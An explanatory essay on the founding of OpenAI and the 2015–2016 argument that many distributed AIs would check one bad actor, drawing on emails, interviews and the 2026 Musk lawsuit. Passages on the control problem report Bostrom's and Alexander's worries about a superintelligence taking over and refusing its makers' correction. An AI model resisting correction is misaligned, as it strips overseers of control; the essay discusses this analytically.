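# The 2015–2016 argument that widely distributed AI is safer than concentrated AI

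## What did people mean by "open" and "safe" AI in 2015?

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a small group of researchers founded OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence laboratory, as a nonprofit in December 2015. They argued that if many people have advanced AI, others with comparable AI can stop anyone who misuses it, whereas nobody could stop a company or government that had it alone. People still dispute this distributed-AI argument, and those who disagreed about it often used "open" and "safe" in different senses.

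### The field in 2015

Most of the excitement in AI at the time came from deep learning, in which engineers build a large network of adjustable parts and train it on examples until it performs a task, instead of writing out the rules themselves. Researchers had explored the technique for decades, and within a few years it had begun to produce the best results in image recognition, machine translation and speech recognition. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told this history in OpenAI's founding announcement, which Conn (2015) reprinted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. They contrasted deep learning with chess, which people had once expected to lead to human-level intelligence but which turned out to need little more than a search through huge numbers of moves. Deep learning looked more general. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of DeepMind, a London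 company that used deep learning to build a program that learned to play Atari video games on its own and became superhuman at several.

None of this was close to human intelligence. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* drew on a week at the field's main technical conference, in Montreal, which OpenAI had timed its launch to coincide with. It judged that even a toddler's level of intelligence would probably take much more than deep learning, and found little in the technical sessions to suggest that AI threatened humanity.

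A few large companies employed many of the best researchers, yet they published much of what those researchers found. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) noted that staff at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and that the companies gave away software for building machine learning systems. He offered a self-interested reason for companies to allow publication, which is that talented young researchers want to show what they can do, so a company that forbade them to publish would struggle to hire them.

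Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, granted in an interview for *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015) that the corporate labs had a good record of publishing, but he complained of a "veil of secrecy" over much of their work. He said their free software helped others do research but didn't give them results to build on. Even so, the field was already fairly open, and OpenAI was proposing to make it more so. Bostrom expected the immediate effect of opening up existing research to be small, since so much of it was already public.

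OpenAI's founders worried most about Google. It had bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported 400 to 500 million dollars (*Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported that Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop AI first.

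Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also appeared in 2014 and sold well. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, would be very hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. Musk said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in January 2015 he pledged 10 million dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which had just published an open letter on making AI beneficial. The subject had also reached public radio. In KVPR's *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side* (2015), the host asked listeners whether machines might one day decide they could do without us. In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

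Funding for work on AI risk lagged well behind the publicity. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few groups working on the problem, at about $1 million each.

### OpenAI on 11 December 2015

OpenAI was announced as a nonprofit research company with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds young technology companies. Sutskever, a deep learning expert from Google, became research director, and Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. Donors including Musk, Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction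 in the first few years. That figure was partly aspirational. OpenAI (2024) disclosed that Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, that Musk had urged a much larger number so as not to sound "hopeless", and that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it gives only one side of the dispute, though it quotes his email directly.

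### What a laboratory can be open about

"Open" sounds like a single setting that a laboratory turns on or off. Bostrom separated at least six things that a developer might disclose:

- source code, the programs themselves, which others can then run and alter
- scientific findings, meaning the algorithms and ideas that usually appear in papers
- data, the collections of examples on which a system trains
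- safety techniques, the methods for keeping a system under control
- capabilities, or what the laboratory's systems can do now and what it expects them to do next
- goals, meaning what the laboratory is trying to build and for what purpose

Each form of openness is a separate choice, and each comes in degrees. Bostrom pointed out that even the most open laboratory of 2015 could have gone further, for instance by running webcams and microphones all day so that outsiders could follow its meetings. He used "openness" without qualification to mean the prompt release of code and the free publication of ideas, and most of the dispute over OpenAI concerned those two. His list has no separate entry for a trained model's weights (its numerical parameters), although whether to publish them became the main dispute after 2023.

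Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, distinguished technical information (papers, data and code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards). She thought code was more dangerous to share than papers or data. Readers of a paper about a neural network often cannot reproduce the result, because so much depends on fine adjustments and on the machines involved, whereas anyone with the complete code of a human-level AI would need only enough computing power to run it. She also thought a laboratory could publish the part of the code that specifies a system's goals and withhold the part that makes it good at achieving them, so that the public could check the goals without being able to build the system.

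OpenAI's announcement was fairly narrow compared with Bostrom's list. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the company would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. They made no promise about data or safety techniques. Altman seemed to go further when the journalist Steven Levy interviewed him and Musk for the launch. He said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the passage in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

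"Open" could also mean either sharing a technology or sharing its benefits. A drug company, for example, can keep a formula secret and still give the pills away. Sutskever drew a similar distinction when he wrote to Musk on 2 January 2016 (the date comes from InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails*). He explained that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should enjoy "the fruits of AI after its built", and that it was fine not to share the science. Sharing a technology also does not guarantee that everyone benefits. Free software does little for a person who lacks the hardware or skill to use it, a limit Bostrom noted when he considered how openness might affect inequality.

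The difference between sharing AI's benefits and sharing AI itself matters a great deal to the distributed-AI argument, which requires that people be able to resist whoever misuses AI. To do that, they need AI of their own, or at least access that the wrongdoer cannot cut off. A company that developed a superintelligence in secret and mailed everyone a share of the profits would distribute the benefits very broadly but still hold all the power. The founders' phrase about AI being "broadly and evenly distributed" could mean either kind of sharing.

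### Takeoff, control and politics

The critics' argument relied on the idea of a hard takeoff, a jump from weak to far superhuman AI that is too fast for anyone else to respond to. Alexander imagined an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and begun building a ring around the sun. His main reason for taking this seriously came from evolution. By his figures, getting from horned cattle to hominids with spears took about twenty million years, while getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. If the gap between a harmless mind and a world-changing one is that narrow, AI research might cross it quickly.

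Karpathy accepted part of this. He told Fan that a chimpanzee-level AI would scare him as much as a human-level one, because nature got from one to the other very quickly. But he was also reassured by the history of his own field, where progress was fast and accelerating but still incremental, with no precedent for a sudden "eureka" breakthrough. These observations don't really conflict, because the first is about how natural selection changed brains and the second is about what researchers had done with computers so far. Both offer little direct evidence about machines that nobody had built yet.

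Bostrom defined the control problem as how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. Alexander's example was Google Maps, which still occasionally directed a driver over a cliff, even though its job is simple, excellent engineers had worked on it for years, and tens of millions of people tested it every day. When that happens, Google corrects the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not let them correct it. Alexander argued that such an AI might understand that its makers never meant to give it a certain drive and keep the drive anyway, much as people would refuse treatment from aliens who claimed to have designed us and wanted to fix a mistake.

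Solving the control problem would still leave what Bostrom called the political problem of getting the people or institutions that powerful AI empowers to use it for the common good. For example, a government could harm its citizens by instructing a perfectly obedient AI to watch the population and pick out dissidents. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, put a version of this problem to OpenAI, asking who would define the "good outcome for all" it aimed for. His comments appear in *What Will It Take to Build a Virtuous AI?* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015), where he also observed that some of the backers held libertarian views that the wider public might not share.

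### Safe from whom, or from what?

In 2015, some people used "safe AI" to mean AI that no tyrant or monopolist could turn against everyone else, while others meant AI that would not escape human control. Bill Hibbard (2016) took the first view in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He was campaigning for open-source AI and wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. Alexander took the second view. Levy had asked the founders what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used their work. Alexander thought that if a villain did command a superintelligence, we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean that someone could control it, which was more than he dared to hope for.

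The founders worried about both dangers and tended to name them together. In his reply to Levy, Altman proposed having many AIs as the remedy both if a single dominant AI "goes off the rails" and if Dr. Evil gets hold of it. Karpathy spoke of AI that might become "dangerous, or used dangerously by people", and described the problem as mainly one of incentives in for-profit companies. He also said that OpenAI was not then actively working on AI safety, by which he evidently meant technical research. At its launch, OpenAI's approach to safety consisted mostly of its nonprofit structure and its habit of sharing.

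The two kinds of safety can call for opposite policies. Publishing the code of a powerful AI would end a tyrant's monopoly on it, but if nobody can control the AI, publishing would also give it to the least careful person with a big enough computer. Krakovna thought people were justified in fearing concentrated power, but she also thought that releasing a complete, untested human-level AI would be extremely unsafe, so she wanted separate decisions about releasing different kinds of information.

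How much weight each danger deserves depends a good deal on how fast AI takes off. Alexander conceded on Slate Star Codex that if AI improved slowly, there would probably be many systems of roughly equal ability and time to adjust them, and who controlled them would become the pressing question. OpenAI's approach made most sense in that world. He thought that after a hard takeoff there would be hardly any time in which people "had" AIs to distribute.

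Even the founding announcement exists in two versions that differ on this point. The text that the Future of Life Institute published on 11 December, which MIT Technology Review quoted at the time, says AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The copy on the company's own website, OpenAI (2015), has only "as possible", as does Alexander's quotation of 17 December. It is unclear when or why the wording changed. The longer version also doesn't specify which of the two dangers "safely" referred to.

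## Why did the founders want a counterweight to Google?

Before helping to start a rival laboratory, Musk tried other ways to restrain Google's AI work. He invested in DeepMind, tried to stop Google from buying it, and asked the president of the United States to regulate AI. Most of this story came out years later, from Musk or people around him, and the accounts differ on dates. The founders' emails are better evidence, but the published ones begin only in May 2015.

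### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk learned to worry about superintelligence partly from Demis Hassabis, one of the three founders of DeepMind, the company Musk would later fear most. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), when the two met in 2012, Musk explained that he wanted to reach Mars so that human consciousness could survive a war or an asteroid strike. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk soon invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work.

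Musk repeatedly warned Larry Page, Google's co-founder and a friend of more than ten years, about the danger of AI, but Page dismissed the warnings. At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise enough money to stop the deal, and Musk spent an hour on Skype pleading with Hassabis not to sell. Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," but Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google.

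The best-known episode is an argument between Musk and Page at one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley. Isaacson dates it to 2013. In his account, Page asked why it would matter if machines someday surpassed humans, since that would just be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of favoring his own species. Musk said he was pro-human. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) dates the quarrel to July 2015, at the party for Musk's 44th birthday. The New York Times article draws on interviews with more than 80 people, including two who had been at the party. In its version, Page predicted that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". Musk himself dated the exchange to 2015 when he testified in 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google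 co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

The date matters because Musk has repeatedly said that this quarrel led to OpenAI. If it happened in July 2015, it came too late to have inspired the idea, because Altman had proposed the laboratory in May and Musk had agreed to a detailed plan in June. If it happened in 2013, about two years passed before anyone proposed OpenAI. The two men may well have had the same argument more than once, but a single insult still seems too simple an explanation for OpenAI's founding.

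The quarrel also may not have ended the friendship. Metz and colleagues write that the men stopped speaking soon after the party. But Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again after he recruited Sutskever from Google, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Fortune (2023) had drawn the same conclusion from Isaacson's biography before the lawsuit. On that account, the break with Page was a result of founding OpenAI and not a reason for it.

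Page's opinions, at least, have a source other than Musk. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing passionately that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which relays the passage from a Wall Street Journal essay, dates the conversation to 2017, but this may be a mistake, since that is the year the book came out.

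The earliest account of Musk's fear differs a little from the later ones. In *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*, an excerpt from a biography published in 2015, Vance describes a dinner at which Musk said he was really worried about Page's work on AI. Musk still considered Page a well-intentioned close friend, but thought he was too ready to assume that machines would always do our bidding, and so "could produce something evil by accident". In this account Page is careless about the control problem, while later accounts have him not much minding if machines replace us. Vance wrote before a lawsuit or a broken friendship could influence the story, so his version is probably the better guide to what Musk believed at the time.

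A counterweight is an odd response to the risk that Google might accidentally build an AI it couldn't control. A second laboratory would help only if it built advanced AI first, persuaded Google to be more careful, or had AI strong enough to contain the damage.

### "If it's going to happen anyway"

Musk met President Obama alone in May 2015 and suggested that the government regulate AI. By Musk's account, which Isaacson reports, Obama understood the danger but was not going to do anything about it.

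On 25 May, Altman emailed Musk the proposal that led to OpenAI. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the field's top 50 or so researchers. He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

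*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* also contains the fuller plan that Altman sent on 24 June. He wanted the laboratory to build general AI before anyone else did and use it for "individual empowerment". He described this as a distributed future and thought it looked safer than the alternatives. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Although the plan was meant to distribute AI, five people would decide what that good was when it wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

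Even if Altman was right that nobody could stop AI, it doesn't follow that he should have built it. People who can't prevent a technology may still affect when it arrives and how carefully people develop it, and a new laboratory could change both for the worse. His conclusion also depends on the new laboratory being safer than Google and having a decent chance of either winning or changing how Google behaves. Altman argues for none of this in the May email, although the nonprofit structure and the June promise to make safety "a first-class requirement" give some reason to expect a more careful developer.

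The case for founding a rival to Google is much stronger if the rival is likely to finish first. In an invented example, Google left alone would run a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, while the new laboratory would run a 10 percent risk and has a one-in-ten chance of finishing first. Founding the laboratory lowers the overall risk from 20 to 19 percent if nothing else changes. But if the competition makes Google hurry, the benefit disappears once Google's own risk reaches just over 21 percent. If the laboratory had even odds of finishing first, Google's risk could rise to 30 percent before the world was worse off. Musk told the team on launch day that he liked the odds, but he had changed his mind by early 2018.

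A rival might also do some good without finishing first. Brockman hoped in January 2018 that OpenAI would keep other developers "honest and open via leading by example". OpenAI could also give safety-minded researchers somewhere to work other than Google. These benefits are plausible but harder to estimate than the effect of finishing first.

Regulation was another option. Altman had been working on a letter calling for it, and in his first email he promised to support it "aggressively". In June he advised waiting to release the letter until the laboratory was under way, partly because he expected more people to support it then. This may have been good tactics, but it meant starting a rival to Google before calling for constraints.

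The main problem with this reasoning is that anyone who distrusts the current leader can use it. Metz and colleagues report that in 2010 DeepMind's founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Musk reasoned the same way in 2023, when he told Isaacson that he was starting an AI company, xAI, because he needed to focus on making AI safe. If everyone who worries about the existing laboratories founds another, the number of laboratories will grow, and whether that makes the world safer depends on whether many AIs can restrain one another.

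### DeepMind and the "one mind" email

OpenAI competed intensely with Google's DeepMind for staff from the day it launched. That morning, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. In the afternoon, Musk congratulated the team and warned them that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". Brockman later wrote that OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch.

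On 19 February 2016, Elon Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, though maybe not 50 percent. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if the company won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Musk wrote that phrase in an exchange about pay, though people often quote it as a diagnosis of DeepMind. Brockman had asked how much to offer new recruits, and Musk was telling him to offer more. Musk cited nothing that DeepMind had said or done, so the email is poor evidence of DeepMind's intentions, though it is excellent evidence of his own fears.

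DeepMind's founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the brain can do, but Metz and colleagues describe them as taking the danger seriously. Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He decided to sell only when large companies began paying enormous sums for researchers. Mustafa Suleyman, another founder, said the goal was to reduce the downsides of AI, not to halt its development.

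DeepMind's founders attached two conditions to the sale. The buyer could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but refused the conditions, so the founders appear to have accepted less money to get them.

It is unclear how much the conditions achieved. Metz and colleagues date the ethics board's first meeting to 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale, in a conference room outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Isaacson, who calls the board a "safety council", says that it never met again and that Musk thought it was worthless. Neither account quotes the sale agreement, so it is hard to tell what Google had agreed to do.

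When Musk hosted the board, he had already been committed for seven weeks to Altman's plan to beat Google to general AI. Reid Hoffman, who also attended, was announced as an OpenAI donor four months later. This might help explain why Google did not call a second meeting, though neither account gives a reason. Because Musk's commitment came before the meeting, the board's failure cannot be why he turned to a rival laboratory, although Isaacson's order of events suggests it was.

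A fairer version of Musk's complaint doesn't depend on DeepMind's philosophy. A company that builds AGI well ahead of everyone else will hold enormous power, even if its founders mean well and a board oversees them. But this concern would have applied equally to a lab overseen by Altman's five trustees.

### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

In 2017, OpenAI's founders faced the problem of concentrated control themselves. They had come to think that competing with Google would take far more money than a nonprofit could raise, and they began negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. In late August, Shivon Zilis, a go-between, sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. Their one non-negotiable demand seemed to be an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their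 own company.

OpenAI (2024) said in a December post, written while it was fighting Musk's lawsuit, that he had demanded majority equity, absolute control and the role of chief executive. Musk's email of 13 September 2017 is milder. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. He wanted about a quarter of the influence on the larger board, and added that if he and his co-founders were opposed by everyone else they had invited to join, they should probably lose.

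Sutskever and Brockman objected on 20 September, in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. They expected that as AGI came closer he would choose to keep his power, whatever he intended now. OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and argued that it therefore made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

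This argument applies the founders' case against Google to Musk, one of the founders. He had feared Page despite calling him well-intentioned, so he could hardly ask his colleagues to rely on his own good intentions. A counterweight controlled by one man might stop Google from dominating the world, but it would also create a second possible dictator.

Musk's proposal did include a way to dilute his control, and nothing in it made a dictatorship inevitable. His critics admitted that the prospect of financial return had kept them from pressing the question of control earlier. They also couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and they asked how AGI connected to his political goals. These details make the email more convincing, because people writing a case against Musk for the public would probably have left out their own failings and their suspicions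 of Altman.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. The talks collapsed, and OpenAI remained a nonprofit for the time being.

By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy, who by then worked for him at Tesla, warned that a lab without the money to compete might make things worse by publishing its research, because Google could copy its advances "for free". He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman and agreed that Tesla was the only path, but wrote that even then the chance of "being a counterweight to Google is small". He left the board in February 2018, and that December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant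 at zero without a dramatic change.

Musk used the word again five years later, in a tweet of 17 February 2023 reproduced by Fortune (2023). He wrote that he had named OpenAI for open source and that it was meant "to serve as a counterweight to Google", but that Microsoft now effectively controlled it. The emails support what he said about Google, but his claim about open source is more doubtful, because the founders had privately discussed limits on what they would release.

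### What the lawsuit added

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in February 2024, accusing them of stealing a charity by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that the jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached a duty to the original mission. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

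The verdict therefore does not settle why the founders started OpenAI, but witnesses discussed it at length. Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a speciesist. He had given much the same explanation before he sued, calling his disagreements with Page over AI safety "the reason OpenAI exists" in a 2023 interview quoted by Business Insider. The founders' published emails from 2015 never mention the quarrel, but they do support his testimony, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI. That claim was an exaggeration, but it matches what he told his new employees on launch day.

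Musk's testimony about the nonprofit is weaker. He said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and the answer was an open-source nonprofit. "I could have started it as a for profit and I chose not to," he testified, according to Quartz (2026). Yet when Altman described his plan for a nonprofit on 20 November 2015, Musk replied that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company with a charity beside it. He also argued in court that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money on it, but later acknowledged that his company xAI was for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

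OpenAI had its own reasons to tell the story a certain way. Its lawyer, William Savitt, attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" over a lost power struggle, and Altman testified that the for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). But the two sides agreed about Google. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers accused Musk of having pushed for a for-profit company himself, in order to compete with Google. Since both sides in court and the emails from 2015 to 2018 describe Google as the rival OpenAI had to match, there is little reason to doubt that the founders saw it that way.

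The emails also call for some caution because both parties to a bitter dispute released them, with redactions. Altman's early messages were partly a pitch to Musk, who was rich and already distrusted Google. They clearly show what Altman thought would persuade Musk, but are less clear about how much Altman himself feared Google.

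## How were many AIs supposed to keep a bad one in check?

When Altman proposed a laboratory to Musk in June 2015, he wrote that a distributed future "seems the safest", but he didn't explain why. The founders gave their reasons over the next fifteen months in interviews, emails and talks.

### From a dinner in Palo Alto to the Levy interview

Musk and Altman seem to have discussed the question before they founded OpenAI. Isaacson writes in his biography of Musk that at a small dinner in Palo Alto, they asked whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many competing systems would be safer because they would provide "checks and balances on one another". *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, on Philip Greenspun's blog, reproduces a longer passage in which Isaacson adds that independent AI bots would work to stop bad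 bots, just as humans work together to stop evil people.

Isaacson published this account in 2023 and quotes nobody on this part of the conversation. His line about bots is so close to what Altman told a journalist in 2015 that it may come from that interview rather than from anyone's memory of the dinner. The two options also mix up how many AIs there are with who owns them. A few AIs could belong to public institutions, and one company could run thousands. If the founders did frame the question this way, they compared Google with its opposite and left out most of the possibilities in between.

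Slate Star Codex quotes at length from the journalist Steven Levy's launch interview with Musk and Altman. Musk told Levy that some people favored many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". He also wanted to tie AI to individual human will. Altman said AI should be freely available to everyone and not belong to a single entity "a million times more powerful than any human".

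Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil. Musk said the founders had debated this question quite a bit. Altman said that most humans are good and their collective force can contain the villains. He thought "many, many AIs" would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. If there were only one supremely powerful AI, he said, nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

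Levy had asked whether openness would give Dr. Evil an AI that he would otherwise lack. Altman instead compared two worlds in which Dr. Evil has AI anyway, one where everybody else has it too and one where only he does. The first is clearly better. But in a third possible world, a careful company has advanced AI and Dr. Evil has none. To prefer wide distribution to that, you have to think the company would probably abuse its AI, lose control of it or fail to keep it from him.

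The clearest version of the argument is in Brockman's draft reply to a Wired fact-checker, who asked him in March 2016 whether OpenAI thought that putting the best AI in as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection against a dangerous AI in private hands. In the draft, published in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman called the idea appealing because many agents with "about the same capabilities" could "keep any one bad actor in check". He added that he wouldn't claim OpenAI had all the answers. He sent the draft to Musk for approval, and Musk replied, "Sounds good".

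Musk made this argument at the Code Conference, a technology event, in June 2016. According to Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'*, he imagined everyone having an AI agent, so that if one person turned out to be a bad actor, "the collective will of others" could overcome him.

### How the founders worded the announcement

The founders included the goal of distributing AI widely in OpenAI's announcement, but not the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains two drafts of the opening from the morning of 8 December 2015, three days before the launch. In his draft, Musk described a philosophy of spreading AI technology as broadly as possible, so that the power of digital intelligence would be "not overly concentrated" and would evolve toward the future that humanity as a whole desired. About an hour later, Altman sent back a shorter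 version, which said AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".

The published text replaced both phrases with a positive goal, that AI should be "broadly and evenly distributed". Musk's wording would have allowed a fair amount of concentration, and Altman's would have ruled out control by a small group. Only the published version specified an even distribution, which matters to the argument because it is close to the equality of capabilities that Brockman later relied on.

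Copies of the announcement differ on whether the phrase ends "as is possible safely", as in Conn's reprint, or "as possible", as on the page OpenAI now displays. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), dated 11 December, the day of the launch, quoted the shorter ending. But it joined the phrase to a sentence from elsewhere in the announcement, so its wording may not be exact.

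These phrases shouldn't be read too closely. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, and people choose words differently when recruiting than when setting out a theory of safety.

### The argument, step by step

None of the founders seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Their statements fit together roughly like this:

1. Someone will build AI that surpasses human intelligence. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and he told Levy he expected OpenAI's own work to surpass human intelligence.
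2. If only one company, government or person has such an AI, nobody can counteract it when it malfunctions or when its owner misuses it. This is Altman's answer to the Dr. Evil question.
3. If developers share AI widely, many people will have AI with about the same capabilities. The phrase is from Brockman's draft reply to Wired.
4. Each AI will do what its user wants. Musk told Levy that AI should be an extension of individual human will, and Brockman and Sutskever repeated this in the announcement.
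5. Most people are good, and they will use their AIs against the occasional bad actor, as Altman argued to Levy.
6. Together they will be strong enough to stop him. Musk said so at the Code Conference.

The conclusion is that the future is safer if many people have advanced AI than if only a few do. Altman stated this in an email on 24 June 2015, before he or anyone else had given most of the premises. By September 2016, Musk was making the more modest claim that wide distribution was the best of the alternatives he could think of.

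The third premise doesn't follow from anything OpenAI planned to do. Altman told Levy that people who repurposed OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. Google or a malicious developer could therefore combine everything OpenAI published with secret improvements of their own. Openness would give everyone access to better AI, but it wouldn't stop one developer from getting far ahead of the rest.

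A lead of this kind might not matter much if everyone else cooperates. Suppose for simplicity that the strength of different AIs adds up, and that a bad actor has a share *s* of the world's total. If a fraction *f* of the remaining strength resists him, the resisters are stronger when *f*(1 − *s*) is greater than *s*, or equivalently when *s* is less than *f*/(1 + *f*). If everyone resists, he needs more than half of all AI power to win. If half of the rest resist, he needs only a third, and if a tenth do, he needs about 9 percent. On these assumptions, how much inequality people can tolerate depends heavily on how much they cooperate.

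But the strength of AIs may not add up in this way. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet, although they gave him a hard game. Armies and factories gain a great deal from numbers, but it's less clear that a million ordinary minds can out-plan one exceptional mind. Altman was worried about an AI a million times more powerful than a human. The sixth premise probably requires the gap between the best AI and the ordinary ones to stay fairly small.

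### Three kinds of bad actor

Brockman's "bad actor" could be a company, a person or a machine. The fact-checker's question covered all three: it was about a "too-smart AI in private hands" that might unleash itself on the world "for malicious ends". The founders usually answered as though one remedy would work for all three, but the case for many AIs is much stronger for some of them than for others.

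The argument is strongest when the threat is a company or government with a monopoly on AI. A monopolist is powerful because other people lack what it has, so giving them something comparable reduces its power even if nobody fights it. Customers could leave a company that abused its position, and other states could defend themselves against a government that tried to dominate them.

Scott Alexander wasn't convinced that a company posed this danger. He argued on Slate Star Codex that governments already restrain companies, as the United States did when it kept threatening to break up Microsoft. He thought a government would probably act against anyone who became even a quarter as powerful as itself. A company could escape this restraint only if its AI became more powerful than the government before officials could react. That would be a hard takeoff, and he already thought OpenAI's approach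 would be useless in one.

This is a good objection where companies are concerned, but it doesn't work if the government has the AI. Having many AIs might not be enough in that case either. A government has soldiers and prisons and can cut off the electricity, so citizens with equally good AI would still be much weaker than the state. The founders said little about how equal AI would lead to equal power.

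The argument is harder to make for a malicious individual, because distributing AI creates some of the danger that the other AIs then have to contain. Altman's analogy with ordinary crime is reassuring up to a point. Most people are decent, but societies also rely on police, courts and locks, and most criminals can do only limited harm before somebody stops them. The analogy works for AI only if attacking with it is not much easier than defending with it, and Altman gave Levy no reason to expect that.

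By September 2016, Musk had a better reply to Levy's question. When Altman (2016), in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, asked him what a good future with AI would look like, Musk said he wanted the "democratization of AI technology", meaning that no company or small group would control it. One of his reasons was that even if the owners of an incredibly powerful AI never misused it, an "evil dictator" or a country's intelligence agency might steal it. He called this a very unstable situation.

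This explains why keeping AI locked up might not keep it from Dr. Evil, which Altman's 2015 answer did not explain. If AI is freely available, the dictator no longer needs to steal it, but his enemies have it too. That protects against someone who wants to conquer other people, since he has to be stronger than they are. It protects much less against someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, since he may only need to be strong enough to do the damage.

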